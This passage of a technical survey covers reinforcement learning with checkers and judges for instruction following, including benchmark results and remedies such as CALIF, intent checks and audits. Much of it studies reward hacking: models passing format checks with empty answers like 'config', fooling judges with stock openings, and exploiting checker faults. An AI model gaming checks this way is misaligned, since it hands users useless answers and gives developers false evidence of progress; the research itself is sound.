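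**Types of constraint.** The researchers added IFEval's constraint types to the 29 training types, five at a time, and the IFEval score was highest with all 25 included. IFBench scores depended less on how many IFEval types were in the training data. A developer who trains on a benchmark's constraint types should therefore expect that benchmark's score to overstate the improvement on other requests.

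**Range of values.** A model may learn "at most 30 sentences" without learning "at most 5". To test this, the researchers trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20, and did the same for other constraints. Training on a separate range consistently gave lower IFEval scores than training on the range used in the test. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the matching range, and often better. Widening the range is easy because a program fills in the numbers.

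Leaving all length constraints or all keyword constraints out of training reduced the IFEval score the most. Leaving out constraints on letter case or format barely affected it. These differences may reflect the starting model more than transfer between categories, since the model already met 94.2% of the format constraints before training but only 68.6% of the length constraints.

**Rewriting.** In some prompts, the model first saw an ordinary answer and then a request to rewrite it to meet a constraint. Adding these to the training of Qwen2.5-7B Instruct, which otherwise used only ordinary prompts, raised its IFBench score from 45.9% to 54.8% but lowered its IFEval score from 89.1% to 86.6%.

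Pyatkin and colleagues also trained *base models*, which have learned to predict text but have had no training as assistants, and prompted them to reason before answering. After training, the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.1% and 53.7% on IFBench, compared with 44.6% for the trained Tülu model. They attribute the higher scores to reasoning, though the base models and the Tülu model also had different starting points and limits on response length. The trained Qwen model was not a usable assistant, as it solved only 15.3% of the problems on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, compared with 83.2% for the trained Tülu model.

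### Combining code with a judge

Most real requests also contain soft constraints, such as tone, which a reward based only on code leaves out. Peng and colleagues designed VerIF to check both kinds of constraint. Code checks length, format and keywords, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, judges all the other constraints in a single pass. Each part gives a score of 1 if the response meets every constraint that part checks and 0 otherwise, and the reward is the average of the two scores. A response with the right tone but too many words therefore gets 0.5.

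The training set has about 22,000 requests with an average of 6.2 constraints each. To avoid unrealistic requests, Peng and colleagues started from existing responses and had a model describe constraints that each response already satisfied. For length constraints, a Python script measured the response and set a limit that it met. Every request should therefore have at least one acceptable answer.

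They trained an earlier version of Tülu 3 8B, which had been through fine-tuning only, and then removed or replaced parts of the reward. All scores are shares of prompts for which the model met every constraint. Multi-IF tests conversations in several languages, with the score taken from the third turn, and CFBench covers a broad mix of constraints:

| Source of the reward | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
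|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.4% | 40.3% | 63% |
| Code for hard constraints, QwQ-32B for soft | 84.5% | 54.0% | 72% |
| QwQ-32B for both | 81.7% | 51.2% | 70% |
| QwQ-32B for soft constraints, hard ones ignored | 76.2% | 52.0% | 73% |
| Code for hard constraints, soft ones ignored | 74.7% | 46.0% | 59% |
| Code for hard constraints, Qwen2.5-72B for soft | 76.9% | 48.5% | 71% |

Code alone gave the lowest score of the five rewards, even on IFEval, which contains only hard constraints. This is probably because about 78% of the constraints in the training data are soft, so the code-only reward didn't cover most of them. IF-RLVR's code-only reward worked much better, on prompts whose added constraints could be fully checked by code. A developer should match the reward to the requests used in training.

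Using QwQ-32B to judge every constraint, with no code checkers, lowered the IFEval score by only about three points, even though judges are poor at counting. The reward rose faster in that run than with code checkers, but the resulting model was worse. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model can more easily satisfy a judge than code without really meeting the constraints.

The judge also took up roughly 80% of the time in each training step, because QwQ-32B needed about 180 seconds on eight processors to score a batch of 512 responses. Peng and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter judge to imitate QwQ-32B's judgments. It took about 120 seconds on one processor, and the model trained with it scored 80.0% on IFEval.

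### Training on checklists

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* has the model write two responses to each request, then uses both a judge and programs to score them against that request's checklist. Each response's total is an average of its item scores, weighted by importance. The method keeps the 40% of pairs whose scores differ most on at least one item and uses them for DPO.

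Training Qwen2.5-7B Instruct this way improved its results on all five benchmarks, but formatting improved least. Its strict ISR on IFEval rose only from 72.5% to 72.6%, while its loose ISR rose from 75.0% to 77.3%. On InFoBench, which has more open-ended requirements, the share of requirements it met rose from 78.1% to 84.1%.

The programs' contribution is unclear. On FollowBench, the full method reached an average ISR of 75.3%, compared with 73.8% without the programs and 73.6% without the judge. But on format constraints alone, the version without programs scored 68.7%, higher than the full method's 64.0%. When training started from the base model, dropping the programs also raised the average ISR on FollowBench, from 51.7% to 55.3%.

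These programs had no test cases, and a pair chosen using a bad program, like the one that accepted the garbled Spanish translation, would teach the model the wrong preference. So this result doesn't mean that code is worse than a judge at checking format.

### Training on the message

A reward measures how good a response was but doesn't identify what was wrong with it. If a response has 125 words and the limit is 100, the checker can calculate that it is 25 words over, but GRPO receives only a 0. Several projects in 2026 tried to use this discarded information.

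Developers can use the checkers' messages to repair faulty examples before training begins. *VISA* (Zeng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) generated training data for a model that answers questions about images. When an example failed a check, the system used the checker's diagnosis to edit the response, rewrite the request or simplify its constraints. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 60.8% on a benchmark for following instructions about images. It scored 60.2% after fine-tuning on data from a pipeline without repairs and 61.2% with them. Other changes to how examples were chosen raised the score to 63.9%.

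DVR's self-training also uses messages indirectly, since they helped produce the revisions that the model learns to prefer. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed this idea into a form of reinforcement learning in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. The model writes a response, receives written feedback and revises it. Training then makes the revised response more likely when the model sees only the original request, because users won't supply feedback in advance.

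The method compares each revision with the average reward of the first responses. Suppose one of four first responses passes and all four revisions do. If the revisions were compared with each other, each would have an advantage of zero, and the model would learn nothing from them. Compared with the first responses' average reward of 0.25, each has an advantage of 0.75.

A second method trains the model to predict the feedback itself. This gives it practice at recognizing errors, even when it never produces a correct revision.

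Song and colleagues tested both methods on Llama 3.1 8B, with a much larger model writing the feedback. The table shows scores for first responses on three of their tests. The puzzles are about working out who is lying, and the writing scores are out of 10:

| Training | Logic puzzles | Mathematics | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 37.6% | 5.71 |
| GRPO with rewards only | 37.3% | 52.6% | 5.92 |
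| Learning from revisions | 80.2% | 54.8% | 6.71 |
| Predicting the feedback | 88.0% | 56.7% | 6.39 |

Learning from revisions was less effective when the feedback indicated only whether the answer was correct, so the content of the feedback mattered. On the puzzles, simply rewarding the model for good revisions left the accuracy of its first responses at 35.2%, slightly below that of ordinary GRPO. Training a model inside a revise loop may therefore improve its revisions without improving its first responses.

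None of these tests involved formatting constraints. The feedback also came from a model with far more knowledge than the one being trained, whereas a word counter can only report a count and the required change. Training on checker messages could therefore produce much smaller gains.

*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies written feedback to formatting constraints. One function checks the response, and a second turns the result into a sentence. If the constraint is a minimum number of different words, for example, the sentence includes how many the response contained and whether that met the minimum. The model receives these sentences as guidance during training.

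### Feedback for individual words

Other methods aim to show the model which parts of a response to change. They build on *distillation*, in which a student model learns to imitate the probabilities that a teacher model gives each token. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes versions in which the teacher is a copy of the student that also receives the checker's feedback. If the feedback mentions commas, the teacher should give commas a lower probability, and the student learns to do the same without the feedback.

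The results so far are mixed:

- *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) found that this kind of training learned from fewer examples than GRPO on reasoning tasks. The benefit grew with the size of the model, but weaker models could do worse than with GRPO, because the teacher has to understand the feedback.
- *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) tried it on programming tasks and got an average success rate of 26.3% with feedback and 30.4% without. The version without feedback won in all three runs, although the results varied widely from run to run.
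- *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that the teacher also passes on preferences unrelated to the feedback. A message about commas might, for example, lead the student to adopt the teacher's choice of words as well.

Zheng and colleagues get a signal for each token without any feedback message. They give the teacher the student's response with the full request, then with each constraint removed in turn, and compare the probabilities it assigns to each token. Suppose the student writes a comma though the user asked for none. If the teacher gives that comma a probability of 1% with the full request and 20% without the comma constraint, the token's score is log(0.01) − log(0.20), or about −3. This penalty applies only to the comma. The method adds up the scores for all the constraints, limits extreme values and combines the result with ordinary distillation.

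With a seven-billion-parameter teacher, the 1.5-billion-parameter student reached an average ISR of 51.4% on the seven benchmarks, compared with 47.6% for ordinary distillation and 41.7% for GRPO with partial credit. The comparison with GRPO is uneven because GRPO did not use a larger model as a teacher. When the student and teacher both had four billion parameters, the student reached 64.3% and the teacher reached 62.8%.

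This approach needs no checker while the student trains, but the teacher was trained with rewards from checkers and judges. It is likely to work better for faults at a particular point in the text, such as a forbidden comma, than for violations of word limits.

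## Can a response pass every check and still answer badly?

Yoon and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro an IFBench request without its constraint. The model wrote a full explanation, and three LLM judges rated it 9.33 out of 10 on average. When the researchers added the constraint to include exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The checker counted five numbers and passed the response, but the judges gave it 2.00.

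An explanation containing five numbers would also have passed, so the model could have met the constraint and still answered the question.

Yoon and colleagues looked for the same problem in other frontier models. They measured constraint satisfaction as the share of IFBench prompts each model passed under loose scoring. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated response quality from 1 to 10, based on how well each response answered the underlying request. Models with higher constraint satisfaction tended to have lower response quality. Every model scored highly on the requests alone, so weaker ability to answer questions doesn't explain this pattern. Quality fell when the constraints were added, and it fell most for the models that met the most constraints.

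A model can therefore score high on IFBench partly because it meets the constraints at the expense of answering well. Leaderboards that report only the checkers' results don't show this.

### What training does to the answers

Training that rewards only the checkers' verdicts is one likely cause of responses that pass every check but answer badly. The Allen Institute for AI has published versions of its OLMo 3 models from before and after their RLVR stage. In all three pairs that Yoon and colleagues compared, the later version met more constraints but gave poorer answers. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the RLVR stage also included other kinds of tasks.

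Their own experiments isolate the cause better. They applied IF-RLVR, which rewards a model for the constraints it meets, to Tülu 3 8B and two small Qwen3 models, the latter with reasoning both on and off. Across the five settings, average constraint satisfaction rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

Quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts where the model failed the check before training and passed it afterwards. It also fell by 1.26 points where the model passed both times, so training made answers worse even when they already met the constraint. For example, one prompt asked the model to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times. Before training, the model met the constraint with a short explanation that scored 7. After training, it answered only "config", which also passed but scored 1.

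Very short responses easily meet many constraints because they contain few words that could break a rule. With reasoning off, the smaller Qwen3 model's average response shrank from 485 tokens to 152. Constraints on individual words, which had been hardest for the models, showed the largest gain in passes and the largest loss of quality.

When a constraint requires length, the model can pad its response. Pyatkin and colleagues print a response to a math problem about the price of flowers. The prompt also required at least 972 words, at least six highlighted sections, the word "interview" at least five times and four other keywords. The trained model wrote the five keywords in bold over and over, which helps meet all of the constraints, but it never addressed the math problem.

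The training also worsened answers to ordinary requests. On AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares answers to general questions, Tülu 3 8B's score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Its scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one to two points, so its knowledge was mostly intact.

### What the reward leaves out

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Even when the checker is completely accurate, the reward is incomplete because it measures only whether the response meets the constraints, not whether it answers the request.

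Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show what is missing. If *x* is the request, *c* the constraints and *y* a response, then:

p(*y* | *x*, *c*) = p(*c* | *y*, *x*) × p(*y* | *x*) / p(*c* | *x*)

The left side is the probability of the response given both the request and the constraints. On the right, p(*c* | *y*, *x*) is the probability that the response meets the constraints, and p(*y* | *x*) is how likely the response is as an answer to the request alone. The last term is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect which one is best. The best response is the one with the highest value of:

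log p(*c* | *y*, *x*) + log p(*y* | *x*)

A checker supplies the first term, and IF-RLVR's reward leaves out the second. Suppose a user asks why leaves change color, requires exactly five numbers, and only three responses are possible:

| Response | Probability given the request alone | Meets the constraint | Probability given both | Checker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An explanation with no numbers | 90% | No | 0% | 0 |
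| An explanation with five numbers | 9.9% | Yes | 99% | 1 |
| "0 1 2 3 4" | 0.1% | Yes | 1% | 1 |

By Bayes' rule, the explanation with five numbers is 99 times as likely as the bare list. The checker gives both the same reward, but training may favor the list because a long explanation can easily include a sixth number by accident.

The omitted term fell during training. For the smaller Qwen3 model, the average log-probability of a token, given only the request, dropped from −1.50 to −5.91, which means the probability of a typical token fell from about 22% to 0.3%. The trained model was writing text that its earlier version would almost never have given as an answer.

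### Rewarding the answer as well

Pyatkin and colleagues tried adding a *preference model*, which scores responses after learning from examples of which responses are better. If *V* is the reward from the checkers and *S* is the preference model's score, the final reward is:

- *V* + 1 if *V* is above 0 and *S* is above 7
- *V* − 0.5 if *V* is above 0 and *S* is 7 or less
- *V* if *V* is 0 or less

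They chose 7 because it was about the average score. Suppose each constraint met is worth one point. A string of keywords that meets three constraints gets 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, while a good answer that meets only two gets 2 + 1 = 3. With the checkers alone, the keywords would have scored higher, 3 to 2.

The bonus restored most of the AlpacaEval score, but at a high price in constraint satisfaction:

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
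|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Trained on checkers alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Trained on checkers and preference model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

About three quarters of the IFBench gain disappeared. Some of that loss may be due to the length of training, since the run with the preference model had completed only 1,100 steps. The method also requires a second model to score responses throughout training.

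**A check on intent.** Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDecorator*, make a good answer a condition for any reward at all. An LLM judge identifies what the user wanted and decides whether the response provides it. The reward is a product of verdicts, each of which is 0 or 1:

reward = intent × (every check by code) × (every check of a soft constraint)

One of their examples is a request for a blog post title in double angle brackets, "like <<title>>". A model could return the literal text `<<title>>`, and a program that looks for paired brackets would accept it. With the intent check, the response scores 0.

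To measure this behavior, they wrote trap requests that invite such shortcuts, and programs that detect the shortcuts: copied placeholders, lists of dummy items, pointless repetition such as "p p p", and section markers with nothing between them. The *hack rate* is the share of trap requests on which the model takes a shortcut. The reward doesn't use these programs, so training doesn't teach the model to avoid detection. However, the programs can detect only the kinds of shortcut that somebody has already thought of.

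The intent check reduced the hack rate from 14.5% to 7.6%. When the reward came from code alone, the rate peaked at 65.7%. The version without the intent check scored 90.0% on IFEval, compared with 83.7% for the full method and 72.6% for Qwen2.5-7B before training, so a developer who looked only at IFEval would have picked the model that had the higher hack rate.

The main drawback is the computation the judge requires. Guo and colleagues ran it on eight extra processors, as many as they used to train the seven-billion-parameter model. A smaller judge also cut the hack rate substantially, but the model's average score on 12 general benchmarks fell from 67.0 to 64.7. With the larger judge, the average was 67.2.

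A model can also learn to fool a judge. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in rewards, describes a training run in which the judge accepted some stock openings as correct answers. By the end, 94% of the model's outputs were the words "Thought Process:".

### CALIF: a band of acceptable likelihoods

Yoon and colleagues' own remedy, CALIF, restores the missing term without a judge. It measures how likely a response is as an answer to the request alone, using a frozen copy of the model from before training. The measure is the average log-probability of the response's tokens:

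ℓ(*y*) = (1/*T*) × [log π(*y*₁ | *x*) + log π(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + …]

Here *T* is the number of tokens and π is the frozen copy. Before training starts, the frozen copy writes two responses to each prompt, one with the constraints and one without. Their values of ℓ, both calculated from the request alone, become the lower limit ℓ₀ and the upper limit ℓ₁. If *r* is the share of constraints that a new response meets, its reward is:

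| Likelihood of the response | Reward | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below ℓ₀ | *r* | It may answer the request worse than the original model did |
| From ℓ₀ to ℓ₁ | *r* + 0.1 if *r* is above 0 | It resembles a normal answer |
| Above ℓ₁ | 0 | It is suspiciously predictable |

If sampling happens to put ℓ₀ above ℓ₁, there is no band, and the reward is *r* up to ℓ₁ and 0 beyond it.

A bonus as small as 0.1 can matter because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. If four responses all meet their constraints and only one falls within the band, the rewards are 1.1, 1, 1 and 1. The advantages are +1.73 for the first and −0.58 for the others, the same as if the rewards had been 1, 0, 0 and 0. This probably explains why CALIF preserved quality with every bonus that Yoon and colleagues tried, from 0.001 to 1. Meeting the constraints still earns more than answering well,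 since an empty response that meets its only constraint earns 1 and a helpful one that misses it earns 0.

Across the five settings, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 27.0% to 34.6% and response quality slightly, to 4.59. IF-RLVR raised constraint satisfaction more than twice as much, but many of the additional responses that passed were poor answers. When GPT-5.6 Sol compared 1,500 pairs of responses, it preferred CALIF's in 1,065 and IF-RLVR's in 222, with the rest counted as ties.

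The improvement also carried over to three benchmarks that use detailed lists of requirements, including soft ones. CALIF beat the original models on 40 of 45 scores, and IF-RLVR did so on 14. IF-RLVR beat CALIF on only four scores, all of which measured format.

Both limits turned out to be necessary. Yoon and colleagues tested variations on the smaller Qwen3 model with reasoning off:

| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Average length in tokens |
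|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| IF-RLVR | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.0% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.7% | 3.51 | 780 |
| A bonus that grows with likelihood | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |

Without the lower limit, the model went back to very short responses. In the last row, the reward simply favored likely text, and the model learned to repeat itself because a phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict. Only 18% of its pairs of neighboring tokens were distinct, down from 71% before training.

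Reinforcement learning often penalizes a model for drifting from its original version. Strengthening that penalty is a simpler remedy, but it didn't work well here. When the penalty was strong enough to bring IF-RLVR's response quality back to 3.98, constraint satisfaction was only 23.0%, less than a percentage point above where it began. Guo and colleagues also found that this kind of penalty didn't prevent high hack rates.

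Replacing CALIF's likelihood band with a bonus from a 30-billion-parameter judge gave somewhat better answers but fewer passes. With the judge, Tülu 3 8B scored 5.43 for response quality and 26.9% for constraint satisfaction, compared with 5.23 and 29.8% with CALIF. The judge used the same rating instructions as the final test, which probably raised the quality score of the model trained with it. CALIF takes less computation, since it needs two responses per prompt in advance and at most one extra calculation for each training response.

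### Does revision have the same fault?

A revise loop stops at the first response that passes every check, so it would accept an empty answer like "No. 0 1 2 3 4". Because the loop doesn't change the model, it can't make the model give empty answers habitually.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether DVR makes responses harder to read. They measured readability, coherence and *perplexity*, which is lower when a language model finds the text more predictable. On their own requests, the scores hardly changed:

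| Model | Readability | Perplexity | Coherence between neighboring sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 62.2 → 61.9 | 18.2 → 19.0 | 0.61 → 0.59 |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.8 → 63.6 | 18.5 → 18.1 | 0.57 → 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.4 → 62.8 | 19.7 → 18.3 | 0.62 → 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.0 → 63.5 | 18.0 → 18.0 | 0.64 → 0.63 |

On a second set of requests, about topic and sentiment, perplexity rose by one to two points for two of the three models tested and by less for the third.

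These measures use only the response text, so they can't detect when an answer leaves out half of what the user wanted. In DVR's sample revision, the model met the sentence limit partly by deleting a sentence about emerging artists, and the shorter text reads just as smoothly. Low perplexity can even be a bad sign, as with the repetitive responses in the last row of the previous table.

In the DeCRIM tests described earlier, an LLM judge preferred the original response somewhat more often than the revised one. This is the closest evidence on content, and it suggests a loss that is real but much smaller than the one IF-RLVR causes.

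Extra attempts don't help once the loop has accepted a bad response. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites earlier work on programming tests, which found that false passes limit how much a system can gain by sampling until something passes, however much computing power it uses. The same applies to empty answers. Suppose 30% of a model's attempts are good and pass, 10% are empty and pass, and 60% fail. The first attempt to pass will be empty 25% of the time, whether the system allows five attempts or 500.

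A developer could add a final step in which a judge compares the revised response with the first draft only on how well each answers the request. Code would still check the formatting constraints, so the judge would not need to count anything.

### How much of the loss is avoidable?

Some constraints make it hard to write a good answer. Pyatkin and colleagues mention a tiramisu recipe that uses no word more than once, and a one-sentence summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet. A user who insists on such a rule has to accept a worse answer. Comparing a constrained response with an unconstrained one, as in the DeepSeek example, therefore measures the unavoidable loss of quality together with the model's own failure.

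Comparing the same prompts before and after training is fairer. The 1.26-point drop where the model passed both times can't come from the constraints, because the model had already met them with better answers. The 2.05-point drop on newly passed prompts is harder to interpret. CALIF's drop on such prompts was only 0.28 points, but it passed fewer new prompts, and those were probably the easier ones.

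Even a common format may reduce accuracy. In tests by Lee and colleagues, most of the accuracy loss came from asking for a format rather than from enforcing it. Models that produced the format correctly lost as much accuracy as those that didn't.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. On 200 grade-school math problems, asking three models for JSON had little effect on accuracy or improved it, while enforcing JSON with a grammar lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. The two sets of tests differ in models, tasks and formats, so a developer can't assume that either result will hold for another model. Measuring accuracy with and without the format is worthwhile before blaming a checker for a poor answer.

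The other objection is that all the ratings of response quality in this section come from language models. Yoon and colleagues instruct the judge to consider depth and creativity, so it could penalize a brief answer to a simple question. Using several judges gives limited protection because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges together were worth about two independent votes.

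But a preference for length can't explain the results, because the model with the longest responses got the lowest quality score. It is also clear without a judge that "config" doesn't explain a function. Human ratings would help establish how large the average loss in quality is.

### When the checker itself is wrong

The checkers discussed so far have been right about the constraints. If a checker makes mistakes, the effect on training depends on the kind of mistake.

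Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyze errors that occur at random. Their key quantity is:

*J* = (share of good responses that pass) − (share of bad responses that pass)

A checker that passes 90% of good responses and 30% of bad ones has a *J* of 0.6. If *b* is the share of the model's responses that are bad, GRPO changes it at this rate:

d*b*/d*t* = −η × (*J* / σ) × *b*² × (1 − *b*)²

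Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except *J* is positive, so the model improves when *J* is positive, learns nothing when *J* is zero, and gets worse when *J* is negative. Improvement is slower when *J* is small. Experiments on programming tasks showed the same change from improving to getting worse at zero.

In theory, then, random errors only delay learning, but a model that learns more slowly will have learned less by the time training ends. Gupta and Joshi report that models in those experiments scored 14.6 to 16.0 when the checker had a *J* of 0.3, compared with 20.8 with a perfect checker.

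A formatting checker always returns the same result for the same text, so its errors are repeatable and a model could learn to exploit them. For example, if a bullet counter mistakes a divider for a bullet point, the model could add a divider whenever it is one bullet short.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested repeatable errors of this kind by building faults into the checker for simple reasoning tasks. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the model solved 85.6% of problems when trained with a correct checker. When the checker also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", accuracy collapsed to 0.6%. When it accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The damage depended on how often the model initially used the word and how much reward it gained by doing so.

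The fault did less harm when it worked less reliably. When "python" worked only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the model didn't learn the trick, and training was close to normal. A fault in a formatting checker normally works every time.

Such faults are hard to notice during training because the reward keeps rising. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, explain how this can happen. Let *p* be the share of responses that the checker accepts and *q* the share of accepted responses that are actually wrong. The share of correct responses is *p*(1 − *q*), assuming that the checker never rejects a correct one. It falls whenever:

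*p* × d*q*/d*t* > (1 − *q*) × d*p*/d*t*

Suppose the share of responses the checker accepts rises from 50% to 80% during training, while the share of accepted responses that are wrong rises from 20% to 60%. The share of all responses that are both accepted and correct then falls from 40% to 32%, but the training log shows only the rise in acceptance.

They also prove that no method can reliably detect the problem from that log, however complete it is. A wrong response that passes gets the same reward as a correct one, so the log would look the same if every accepted response were correct. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the log can guarantee fewer wrong responses without also risking the correct ones. The proof also covers empty answers if a correct response has to answer the request. CALIF offers no guarantee, so it doesn't contradict this result. It assumes that the probability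 the original model assigns to an answer is a good guide to the answer's quality, which held in the five settings tested.

The proof's remedy uses information from outside the checker. Moya and colleagues get it from *audits*, in which a more reliable source labels some of the accepted responses. Training then makes the labeled errors less likely, leaving out any part of that change that would slow the rise in acceptance.

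One experiment tested audits on a small model that had to replace a series of digits according to a rule. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending but a wrong beginning. With ordinary GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted response raised the share of correct responses to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

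The experiment exaggerates the danger, because the researchers had first taught the model to copy the hint. The audits also had perfect labels, which are easy to get for digits but not for essays. For formatting constraints, the equivalent audit is to have people regularly read a sample of the responses that pass, alongside the original requests.
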